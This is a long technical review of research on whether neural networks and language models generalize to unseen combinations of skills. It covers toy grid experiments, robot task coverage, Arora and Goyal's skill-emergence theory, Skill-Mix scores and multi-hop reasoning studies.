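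With one combination per value, the table would contain only 11, 24 and 56, and the other cells could not be worked out. With two combinations per value, arranged as they are here, a single chain of comparisons connects every color and shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that this holds for any number n of values per property. Real representations have many numbers instead of one, which lets a simple classifier read off color and shape separately, provided that the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent. The training set must then contain 2n of the n² cells, which is 67% of a grid with three values per property and 2% of a grid with 100.

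The proof assumes that the representations are already additive, but the networks in the experiments developed such representations only after seeing most of the grid. So the proof explains why a network with additive representations needs few extra examples to handle new combinations, but not how it acquires those representations.

One possible source is earlier training on other data. Uselis and colleagues took CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, and worked out the vectors for each value from two combinations, as in the example. For some properties, including color, orientation and background, the better of the two models was right more than 90% of the time on new combinations. CLIP was best with color and DINOv2 with shape. Neither was perfect, and classifiers trained on their representations still improved when they saw more combinations. Pre-training had therefore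 made up for some of the missing coverage of the grid.

### Choosing K modules out of M

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Their tasks combine up to K skills, which they call modules, from a set of M, so the number of tasks grows roughly as M^K. For example, there are 210 ways to choose four modules from ten, and 177,100 ways to choose six from 25.

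In the main experiments, each module was a table of numbers. To make a task, Redhardt and colleagues scaled the chosen tables by factors between 0.5 and 1, added them and used the sum as the weights of a small network. The learner, a plain fully connected network, received an input and a description of the task and had to predict the small network's output.

With more training tasks, the learners began to succeed on tasks they had never trained on, even when training left out more than 90% of all tasks. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger learners did better, although they can also memorize more. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than the plain networks did.

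As long as the network was large enough, it made little difference whether the task was described by a list of modules, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or just some examples. Redhardt and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated grid world where the learner had to act on several preferences at once, though accuracy there was lower, at 82–92%.

A network that stored every task separately would have to grow exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a far smaller one is enough. For any number of modules M and any error ε, some network with on the order of M + 1/√ε neurons reproduces every task in the family to within ε. They prove it by building the network:

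1. Its first layer adds up the scaled tables for the current task. Weighted addition is what network layers do anyway, and the cost grows in proportion to M.
2. The next layers multiply the total by the input. Layers of this type can't multiply directly, but xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, so it is enough to be able to square numbers. The network approximates the curve of a square with short straight segments. Ten times as many segments make the error a hundred times smaller, which is where 1/√ε comes from.
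3. The last layers carry out the rest of the small network's calculation, which is the same for every task.

Doubling the number of modules therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed for the modules, while the number of six-module tasks grows about 64-fold. This answers one version of the counting argument, that a network would have to be impossibly large to handle all the combinations. Redhardt and colleagues leave open whether training will find this network, but it becomes simpler relative to memorizing as the number of modules grows.

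The learners failed when one module was missing from training, as one would expect, and did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. Having a few very common modules did not hurt performance. The learners also did worse when Redhardt and colleagues split the modules into two groups and never put modules from different groups in the same training task.

The number grid helps explain that last failure. Suppose that red and green appear only with squares and circles, while blue and yellow appear only with triangles and stars. Every value has two partners, as in the earlier example. Adding 5 to red and green and subtracting 5 from square and circle leaves every number in the training set unchanged, but it raises the number for a red triangle by 5. A learner therefore can't tell from the training data which version is right. Redhardt and colleagues give a similar proof for their own tasks,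 and it applies to any learner, however large.

### Where the two studies agree

The titles suggest a disagreement mainly because the two groups scaled different things. Uselis and colleagues added pictures of the same combinations and saw little benefit, while Redhardt and colleagues added tasks, which were new combinations. Both studies found that more combinations help. In the training sets where four times more pictures did not improve results, no two combinations shared a color or a shape, so these sets would count as disconnected in Redhardt and colleagues' terms.

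The networks needed over 75% coverage in one case and under 10% in the other. Part of the difference comes from the number of possible combinations, because even a small share of a large space can contain a lot of variety. In a grid with ten values per property, 75% coverage means that each value appears with seven or eight partners. If each task combines six of 25 modules, a training set with only 5% of the possible tasks contains 8,855 tasks, and each module appears in more than 2,000 of them.

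The problems also have different structures. The image networks had to discover from raw pixels that color and shape are separate. The learners in the other study got a task description that identified the modules, though sometimes in scrambled form, and the modules combined by simple addition. So neither percentage can be carried over to another domain.

A study of simulated robots gives a better idea of what coverage has to include. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They chose 16 tasks that contain every pair of choices, such as an object and a container, exactly once. One way is to number each set of choices from 0 to 3, add the object's number to the container's, divide by 4, and use the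 remainder as the button's number.

Robots trained on the 16 tasks succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48. Robots trained on all 64 succeeded 78.6% of the time. When demonstrations were scarce, concentrating them on the 16 tasks worked better than spreading them over all 64. So once the important pairs are in the training set, extra examples of the same tasks can help more than examples of new ones.

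This helps when the space is large. Five such choices give 1,024 possible tasks, but 16 well-chosen tasks (1.6%) can include every pair. If covering pairs or even sets of four were generally enough, the counting argument would no longer hold for language models either, since by the earlier count a web-sized corpus can contain nearly every set of four skills. But Wang, Wu and colleagues caution that longer tasks may depend on larger groups of choices.

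They also found a case where the choice of pairs matters. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second object's container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on a later part of the instruction. The researchers kept 12 training tasks but cut the number of pairings between the first object and the second container from 12 to 4. Success on new tasks fell, and the robot more often put both objects in the same container. A dataset that varied everything except this pairing would look diverse but lack the variety the robot needed.

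Another of their experiments tested the same problem as the red squares, but with robots. Robots trained on four tasks, in which each object was always paired with the same container and button, succeeded on only 0.4% of the other 60. After further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, their success rate was 54.7%. The tasks were no longer unseen, but robots given the same total amount of training data without the earlier stage did much worse. The researchers concluded that the robots had already learned the movements and lacked only the link between instructions and movements. When only that link is missing, a small amount of varied data can fix a failure that looks like a missing ability.

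### Combinations that only look new

Order made no difference in Redhardt and colleagues' tasks, because the modules were added together. Order does matter in a computer program, where each step works on the result of the one before. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two to six functions applied to short strings of letters. Some networks learned to give only the final answer, while others also learned to write out the intermediate results.

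In one set of experiments, the functions were random substitution tables, which replace each letter with another. The networks that gave only the final answer trained on 80% of the possible sequences of functions and scored 0% on the rest, at every length. They had seen each function many times and did well on new strings when they had trained on the sequence. Six small tables determine every answer, but these networks did not learn that compact rule. The networks that wrote out intermediate results were almost always right.

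With more ordinary functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, the final-answer networks often scored between 70% and 100% on unseen sequences. Pruthi and colleagues traced most of this success to composition equivalence, their term for different sequences amounting to the same function. For example, sorting the letters and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting them. A network trained on one order has therefore already learned the function that the other order computes.

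To check this, they grouped sequences that gave matching outputs on at least 1% of random strings, and varied how many test sequences shared a group with a training sequence. Accuracy rose from almost zero when none did to between 70% and 80% when all did. The cutoff matters a lot. With a 95% cutoff, the networks scored 84% on test sequences that shared no group with a training sequence, because many of these still partly matched training sequences.

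A sequence can be new even though the network has already seen the function it computes, which seriously weakens such tests as evidence that networks generalize. Exact equivalence can't explain Redhardt and colleagues' results, because their definition requires every set of modules to give a different function. But tasks that share most of their modules presumably have similar outputs, and nobody has measured how much that similarity helped.

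Pruthi and colleagues also studied module coverage, their term for how closely the training set matches the test set in where each function appears in a sequence and which functions appear next to it. Accuracy fell steadily as the positions in the two sets diverged, and writing out the intermediate results did not prevent this. For example, a network that has mostly seen "sort" as the first step may do badly when that function comes last.

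Pruthi and colleagues then ran a test closer to practical use, giving Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, extra training on predicting the output of computer programs. Accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and barely rose when it didn't. Replacing function names with random strings did not change the pattern. Real programs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of this equivalence, and they don't claim it is the only cause.

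### Predicting which combinations fail

If nobody can collect every combination, it would help to know in advance which ones a model will get wrong. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate this without running the model on the combinations. They start from the fact that a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts can't all be at right angles. They hypothesize that two concepts with similar directions interfere with each other when both are active.

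For each concept, the researchers recorded the model's internal vectors on examples of that concept alone or, in SCAN, averaged them over many commands. They then scored each combination by the angles between its concepts' vectors. The score is based on the absolute value of the cosine, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors along the same line.

They first tried the method on SCAN, training small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the commands. They always used 100,000 training examples, so only the coverage changed. At low coverage the concepts clustered by role, with actions in one group and modifiers such as "twice" in another. At higher coverage they spread out more evenly. Each network whose overall accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect tended to fail on the commands with the most interference.

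The method also worked on real language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One test used two-part questions, such as the birth year of *1984*'s author, and included only those for which the model could answer both parts separately. When Lu and colleagues grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.86 for the smallest model. In another test, which asked for facts in different languages, the angles between a fact and a language predicted errors better than the baseline in every case except Chinese on one model, possibly because that model had learned many facts directly in Chinese.

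These are correlations, so the angles might reflect something else that makes a combination hard, and the scores rank combinations but don't predict with certainty which will fail. A ranking is still useful for choosing which data to add. For example, a developer who can't afford to translate everything into Russian could translate the topics where the model is most likely to go wrong. The counting argument treats all missing combinations alike, but these results suggest that failures are concentrated among combinations that developers can partly identify beforehand.

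### What toy networks leave open

Experiments with small networks show that success can extend well beyond stored examples. Redhardt and colleagues' learners handled thousands of combinations they had never seen, with no special machinery for combining skills, and other networks completed tables of modular arithmetic. The failures are also real, but each was found with a particular training set and a particular kind of network. We can't infer from a three-layer transformer's 0% score on chains of substitution tables how a frontier model would do on the same chains.

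Researchers also can't directly determine how much coverage a language model needs. In the toy experiments, they wrote the list of skills themselves, so they could count exactly what was missing, but nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the process that generates real data is mostly unknown, and so is the training distribution that would be good enough. Even among simple pairs of nouns and adjectives, Uselis and colleagues found that most possible combinations never occurred in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned pictures. The missing pairs included some that are easy to imagine, such as a melted apple.

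Most of the toy training sets also gave every skill about the same amount of practice. Real data is uneven, and both CLIP and Redhardt and colleagues' learners had trouble with rare parts. A language model might therefore fail on a combination because it has barely learned one of the skills, even if it passes a simple test of that skill. In that case, more examples of the rare skill would help, without having to include the combination.

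However, toy results may overstate how many combinations a large model needs in its training data for any one domain. Toy networks start untrained, while a language model has already been trained on trillions of tokens about other things when it is given a new combination. The pre-trained image models did better than networks trained from scratch at the same coverage, and the same could be true of language.

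To connect their findings to large systems, Redhardt and colleagues asked four image generators for scenes such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. They used another model to judge the pictures, and tested whether a simple classifier could read the requested parts from the generator's internal activity. The generators tended to draw a type of scene correctly when the classifier could read its parts, and this relation accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success. That fits the idea that combining parts successfully depends on keeping them separate inside the network. But the study didn't control the generators' training data, so it can't show whether more combinations in that data would have produced such separate representations.

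## From lower prediction error to unseen combinations of skills

The counting argument depends on the premise that a learner is reliable only on combinations it has seen or nearly seen. The main theoretical reply is *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, in which Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that language models must already succeed on a great many unseen combinations, because otherwise the models' prediction error on new text could not have fallen so far. They also derive how quickly scaling up models should improve their performance on larger sets of skills.

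### Linking prediction error to skills

Arora and Goyal describe a diagram with skills on one side and texts, from a paragraph to a few pages long, on the other. A line joins each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. They assume each text needs k skills, drawn at random from a long list. One of their examples is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about permits and demonstrations.

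Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because writers can continue most sentences in several ways. The rest is excess loss. Readers know that the councilmen feared violence, so if a model gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability, all of its loss on that question is excess. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average loss on multiple-choice questions like this one closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

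They take the size of the excess from a scaling law for the Chinchilla family of models:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the unavoidable part. Making both N and D ten times larger roughly halves the rest.

A lower average doesn't guarantee progress on most skills, since the remaining errors could all fall on texts that share a few skills. Arora and Goyal therefore allow the errors to fall anywhere, and use the random mixing to limit the damage. Every text that needs one skill also needs several others, so a small number of wrong texts can't ruin many skills at once. Let θ be the share of texts that the model gets wrong. At least 1 − α of the skills then have an error rate of at most βθ, for any α and β that satisfy

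H(θ) < kθ [βα log β + (1 − βα) log((1 − βα) / (1 − α))]

where H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ). For example, if each text needs eight skills and the model gets 10% of texts wrong, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 31% or less.

### From single skills to sets of eight

To extend the result to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal group the texts at random in twos and count a group as wrong if either text is wrong. If a tenfold increase in scale cuts the model's errors from 10% of texts to 5%, the model then gets about 10% of the groups wrong. Each group needs 16 skills, which make eight pairs. These numbers match the earlier example, with pairs in place of single skills, so the formula again guarantees that at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of 31% or less.

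Each further tenfold increase doubles the size of the set. Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills, in which a model is already good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2.

| Training tokens | Excess loss | Skills in a set handled equally well | Possible sets of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10^11 | 1/2 | 2 | 5.0×10^7 |
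| 10^12 | 1/4 | 4 | 4.2×10^14 |
| 10^13 | 1/8 | 8 | 2.5×10^27 |

Even if a new set of eight skills began at every token, the largest model's training text would include only about one in 250 trillion of the possible sets. Yet the theory predicts that this model will handle most sets of eight as well as the smallest model handled single skills.

This is possible because the scaling law describes loss on text the model did not train on. If skills mix at random and each text needs at least eight of them, nearly every new text contains sets of skills the model has never seen together. A model that failed whenever the set was new would fail on nearly all new text, and its loss would stay high. The theory uses the falling loss as evidence that networks learn to combine skills, and derives how widely that success must be spread across combinations. It doesn't explain how networks learn to do this.

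### Where the assumptions are weakest

This argument depends mainly on the assumption that skills mix randomly, which is least realistic for rare combinations. If skills occur independently, a combination of common skills can't be especially rare. In real text it can be, as with the melted apple that never appeared in 400 million captions. Arora and Goyal allow for separate kinds of text, such as finance or mathematics, with random mixing within each. But they can't predict how fast the loss falls for each kind, and their guarantee covers only text like the training data, which excludes any combination that no existing kind of text calls for.

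The theory also does not specify what it means to combine skills. A text counts as combining four skills whether it needs them in four separate sentences or needs each skill to work on the result of the one before. Good performance on the first type of text could hide failures on the second, the type the small networks had trouble with when they had to chain substitution tables.

Arora and Goyal don't have to assume that errors are spread evenly over skills, but their limit on how uneven the errors can be is loose. Suppose there are 1,000 skills and each text needs eight. A model that gets 10% of texts wrong could still fail on every text that needs any of 13 particular skills. About 5% of all sets of four skills include at least one of those 13, so the theory is compatible with complete failure on billions of combinations.

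Rare and complex skills are the most likely to be among the 13. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much more common than others. In their analysis, a network with limited capacity keeps the features (pieces of information about the input) that reduce its total loss the most. How much a feature reduces the loss depends on how common its task is and how much the feature matters within that task. Narrow networks briefly learned a rare task each time an example appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote what they had learned. Wider networks retained it until the next example.

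Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In their theory, a model that is too small fails to learn part of the data even after unlimited training.

Each tenfold step in the table enlarges the model as well as the dataset, so more data alone would help less. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a 31% cut in excess loss from ten times more data, compared with about half if the model grew tenfold too. Unlimited data would divide the excess by three at most, so in Arora and Goyal's terms the sets of skills the model could handle would at most triple in size. These estimates assume that the scaling law continues to hold and that developers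 can find enough new text of the same kind.

### Scaling as the acquisition of separate skills

In a related theory, the quantization model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and it acquires skills in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, the loss also falls as a smooth power law, as with Hutter's memorizer. *Position* (2025) describes a small network that learned artificial puzzles with power-law frequencies and showed the expected scaling.

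In the version that *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses, a model can learn a skill only if the training data contains enough tokens that involve it. If one in a million tokens involves a skill, and the model needs 1,000 such tokens to learn it, the model needs a billion tokens in total. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out in its own derivation that repeating the same corpus doesn't add any new rare skills.

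The prediction for combinations depends on what counts as a skill. If each combination is a separate skill, a model can't learn the rare ones until it sees examples of them, and the theory becomes a version of the counting argument. If only the parts count as skills, a model can handle the combinations as soon as it has learned the parts. The quantization model is compatible with either case, while Arora and Goyal predict something in between, with models learning sets of skills later than single ones.

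### Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), including Arora and Goyal, turned the theory into a test called *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. They picked k skills and a topic at random, then prompted a model to write a text about the topic that illustrated all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The prompt included a definition and an example of each skill, and the model could revise its first answer.

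In one case, GPT-4 had to write about dueling using a metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is usually true to a particular case). Its duelist considered victory as certain as an object's fall, claimed to be nimble like most duelists of such renown, and said only uneven ground could explain a defeat. GPT-4's first attempt was one sentence too long, but it corrected this when asked to check its work.

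An answer earns one point for each skill it shows and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit. GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Models had three attempts at each of 100 combinations, and the best attempt counted. The table shows the share of combinations with full marks. In the stricter version, Yu and colleagues left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it.

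| Skills combined | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | not tested | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 29% | 8% |

These scores are from 2023 and don't show how many skills a current model can combine, but the decline is still informative. GPT-4 earned 96% of the skill points for pairs and 84% for sets of six, counting answers that lost one of the other three points as zero. A model that missed each skill independently 16% of the time would get all six right in 35% of cases, close to the actual 29%. Much of the decline may therefore come from ordinary errors adding up, and less of it from any special difficulty in combining more skills.

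The grading is a weak point. When LLaMA-2-70B did the grading, its own score on pairs rose from 28% to 90%. Human graders would not easily fix this. Yu and colleagues asked five language researchers to grade the same five answers, and the researchers differed from one another about as much as GPT-4 differed from their average.

### Could the combinations have been in the training data?

Yu and colleagues estimated how often each combination should appear in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. After removing the common skills, they put the average skill in at most 1.44% of short passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The corpus has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with k given skills and a given topic is at most

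0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 5×10^10

For sets of five this comes to 0.07, so at most 7% of the combinations can be in the corpus. GPT-4 got full marks on 12%, so at least two-fifths of its successes were new. For sets of six the formula gives 0.001 and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%, so nearly all its successes were new. For sets of four the formula gives 4.7, which is above 1, so the calculation can't establish that any of the successes were new.

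The result for five skills depends heavily on the size of GPT-4's training corpus, which OpenAI has not disclosed. A corpus ten times as large would raise 7% to 68%. The result for six would still hold, since 0.1% would rise only to 1%. The combinations would also be more common if the skills tend to occur together, and Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs. The number of successes is probably small too. If they simply dropped every combination that included a common skill, about 40 sets of five and 32 sets of six remained, and GPT-4 succeeded on roughly five of the 40 and three of the 32.

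The evidence shows that models can produce some combinations of skills that were not in their training data. But a score of 8% is far from reliability on every combination, even for language skills that the prompt defines.

### Practice at combining

In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write texts with one, two or three skills and kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-13B on all the texts they kept, then tested it on combinations of other skills, such as logic and reasoning about what people believe, which had appeared only in the single-skill texts.

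| Extra training | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one skill | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Texts with one or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Texts with one, two or three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

Training on single skills raised the model's score on single skills from 46% to 87%, but barely helped with sets of three or more. Training on combinations did help, even though none of them contained the tested skills. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general ability to combine skills. Mistral-7B, another small model, improved more, reaching 26% with four skills and 13% with five.

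The type of text mattered more than the amount. On a test with all the skills, training on 8,000 texts, some with three skills, raised the score on sets of three to 30%, while training on about 10,000 texts with at most two skills raised it to 17%. Because GPT-4 had both written and graded the material, Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus. Its grades were higher but also showed a large improvement.

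These gains go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which guarantees only combinations of no more skills than appear together in the training texts. However, ordinary pre-training text surely contains passages that combine four or five skills, so the extra training may have brought out an ability the models already partly had. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the tested skills were fairly similar to the practiced ones.

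Skills that a model learns separately can fail badly when combined. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and represents each skill as a small block of learned numbers placed in front of the input. It reports that separately learned skills can work together without further training. One of its tests is Skill-Mix, graded by GPT-5. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines the method more closely, using skills such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighboring digits. Its replication of the earlier experiment gave success rates of 44% to 90% with the skills in one order and only about 13% in the other.

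Across seven sets of models and tasks, the average success rate was at most 7.6% when the model had to apply two skills in a single call. When it applied the first skill, wrote out the result and applied the second in another call, it succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. Training a skill next to particular partner blocks raised the typical single-call score to 98% on one model and 95% on another. But when new blocks that had learned the same operations replaced those partners, the scores fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The model had apparently learned to work with the specific blocks used in training.

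This shows how much Arora and Goyal's result depends on training texts that mix skills. It doesn't refute their theory, which concerns skills learned from such texts. But collecting more examples of each skill separately would not give their result, and neither would adding skills to a finished model one at a time.

### The order in which skills appear

If models learn sets of skills later than single skills, that order should be visible during pre-training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of models saved at regular points in training. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task counted as learned when accuracy first passed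 a fixed level.

Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation, then harder tasks that needed several steps. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the composite task no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both. When Liu and colleagues defined learning relative to each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They think this is because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score without really being able to do the task.

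The usual order fits Arora and Goyal's theory, but it would also fit others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several possible reasons why networks learn some skills before others, including how common the skills are and whether one depends on another. Liu and colleagues didn't test Arora and Goyal's prediction that pairs need ten times the scale of single skills. They also didn't check whether the composite tasks were absent from the training data, and "RUNNING" must appear many times on the web.

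Liu and colleagues also used the learning curves of tasks that a model represented similarly internally to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would change during training. The average error, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 when they used both simple and composite tasks and 0.24 when they used only simple ones. Composite tasks therefore have something in common that can't be seen in their parts, which would make sense if models have to learn to combine skills as well as learn the skills themselves. On most tasks that combined spelling a word backwards with another operation, accuracy stayed at zero throughout the training they followed, which for some models meant a trillion tokens.

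## Questions that need several steps in a single pass

Many questions can be answered only by following a chain of facts. One example is "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" The first step, or hop, leads from Johansson to 1984, and the second leads from 1984 to the United States. "The teacher of the father of Ann" also has two hops, and "the boss of the teacher of the father of Ann" has three.

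A model that writes out its reasoning can write "1984" and then go through its layers again with the year as part of its input, so each pass needs only one lookup. A model that answers in a single pass, which researchers also call latent or implicit reasoning, must do both lookups in order within that pass to produce "United States", and the year exists only as a pattern of numbers inside the network.

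People usually let current models write out steps on hard problems, although long chains accumulate errors. Single-pass answers are still a good test of the counting argument because they show whether training has taught the network to combine what it knows without writing out steps.

### What each extra hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They split the people into five groups of 100, and each relation linked a person to a random person in the next group. The training text contained all of these facts and some of the possible multi-hop questions about people in the first group. They tested the models on held-out questions and counted a task as learned if accuracy passed 80%.

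With 100 people to ask about and 20 relations for each hop, there are 100 × 20² = 40,000 two-hop questions. Each further hop multiplies the number by 20.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The amount of training data needed grew tenfold with each added hop, much as the counting argument would suggest, but the share of possible questions that the network had to see halved. After training on 2 million four-hop questions, it scored 100% on a sample of the other 14 million, so it had learned something more compact than a list of answers. If both trends continued, seven hops would take 2 billion training questions, which is only 1.6% of the possible ones but far too many to be practical for such a small world.

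These figures are rough, because Yao and colleagues tried only 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 times the two-hop amount. Accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 4.9% with 5 times as many questions to 94.6% with 10 times as many. On four-hop questions, it rose from 6.3% with 50 times as many to 100% with 100 times as many. The real thresholds could therefore be little more than half the numbers in the table. They also never tried fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions, so the 50% is only an upper limit.

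The share of questions needed for training does seem to fall from three hops to four. Training on 12.5% of the questions was enough for four hops but not for three. The four-hop networks trained for twice as many steps, but the difference also appeared on a smaller dataset where the number of steps was equal. There, training on 16% of the questions gave 12.6% accuracy on three hops and 96.4% on four.

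In a further test, every four-hop question began with the same two relations, and 20,000 training questions were enough, even though each answer still depended on four facts. Long chains therefore needed so much training data mainly because of the number of possible sequences of relations, and less because of the number of facts the network had to join.

Inside the trained network, each person along the chain appeared in a deeper layer than the one before, so a network with too few layers can't fit the whole chain. On the smaller dataset, a two-layer network scored 31% on two hops. A three-layer network scored 96% on two hops but 55% on three, and a four-layer network scored 100% on three hops and 83% on four. Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers must eventually grow with the number of hops, assuming the network's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question.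 That bound is too loose to explain the experiment, because for a network as wide as theirs that uses 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million hops.

Larger networks, with up to 770 million parameters, needed about as much data as the small ones, and so did a network already pre-trained on ordinary text. The order of the training data made a much bigger difference. A network trained first on two-hop questions and then on three- and four-hop ones needed only 100,000 four-hop questions (0.6% of those possible) instead of 2 million, along with 132,000 easier ones. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped much less, and the network still needed 2 million four-hop questions.

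### Learning by substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, asked how far a learner could get by only swapping fragments that it had seen behave alike. Suppose the training questions show that Ann's teacher and Bob's father were born in the same city and work for the same company. They also show where Ann's teacher went to school, but not where Bob's father did. A learner that treats the two phrases as interchangeable can fill in the missing school without knowing that both refer to a man called Carl, whom the training data never mentions.

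The substitution coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from its examples by one or more swaps of this kind. Chang and colleagues call it k-coverage. A swap counts only if the two fragments agree in at least k shared contexts and disagree in none. Ann's teacher and Bob's father agree in two contexts (city and company), so the swap counts for k = 1 and k = 2 but not for k = 3.

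To test the idea, they trained transformers on two-hop questions in which both steps were random tables, so swapping was the only way to get unseen questions right. Each question had three inputs with 50 possible values each. After training on 10,000 questions, the transformers did better on test questions supported by more shared contexts. On questions outside the coverage, their accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long they were trained.

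One shared context was not enough in practice. For k = 1, a training set of 5,000 questions covered every test question, as long as each single step had appeared in training. But the networks needed about 20,000 training questions to get nearly all of these test questions right.

Chang and colleagues proved that with n possible values for each input, the training set has to grow roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) to cover all such two-hop questions. A rough calculation gives the same exponent, using the n³ possible questions and the roughly n fragments that lead to each hidden intermediate result. For example, "Ann's teacher" and "Bob's father" both lead to Carl.

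1. If the training set has N questions, it contains any particular one with probability p = N / n³.
2. Two fragments with the same result both appear in a given context with probability p². There are n contexts, so the chance that they share at least k of them is about (np²)^k when np² is small.
3. For swaps to connect all n fragments, each fragment needs about one partner on average. That requires (np²)^k to be about 1/n.
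4. Solving for p gives n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives N.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k rises. At k = 2, doubling the number of values multiplies the data the learner needs by about 4.8 and the number of possible questions by eight. So here too the learner needs more data but a smaller share of the possible questions, although this happens as the number of values grows, not the number of hops.

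The networks behaved much as the theory predicts. The measured exponent for two hops was 2.13 with 68 million parameters, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion, so a network about 20 times larger needed no less data. For three hops, which the proof doesn't cover, it was 2.58.

Writing out the intermediate results reduced the three-hop exponent from 2.58 to 1.76. With ten times as many values, the network would then need about 58 times as much data instead of 380 times. The exponent for five hops with written steps was 1.80, so the two extra hops barely changed how fast the data requirement grew.

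Written steps did not fix failures on one kind of task, in which the same input affects the answer along two paths. Suppose a bus depot and the day of the week determine which driver is on duty, and the driver, the day and the stop determine when the bus arrives. The day then affects the arrival time both directly and through the choice of driver. Depot A on Monday and depot B on Tuesday may have the same driver, but a learner can't swap one for the other, because the driver keeps a different timetable on Tuesdays. It can only swap depots that have the same driver on the same day, so it has to learn about each driver separately for every day.

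On a random task with this structure, the networks did not reach full accuracy even after training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible questions. A network with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better. Accuracy reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but the network still had no single representation of the equivalent of a driver. Under training conditions that had been enough for ordinary two-hop questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy but did not make it perfect.

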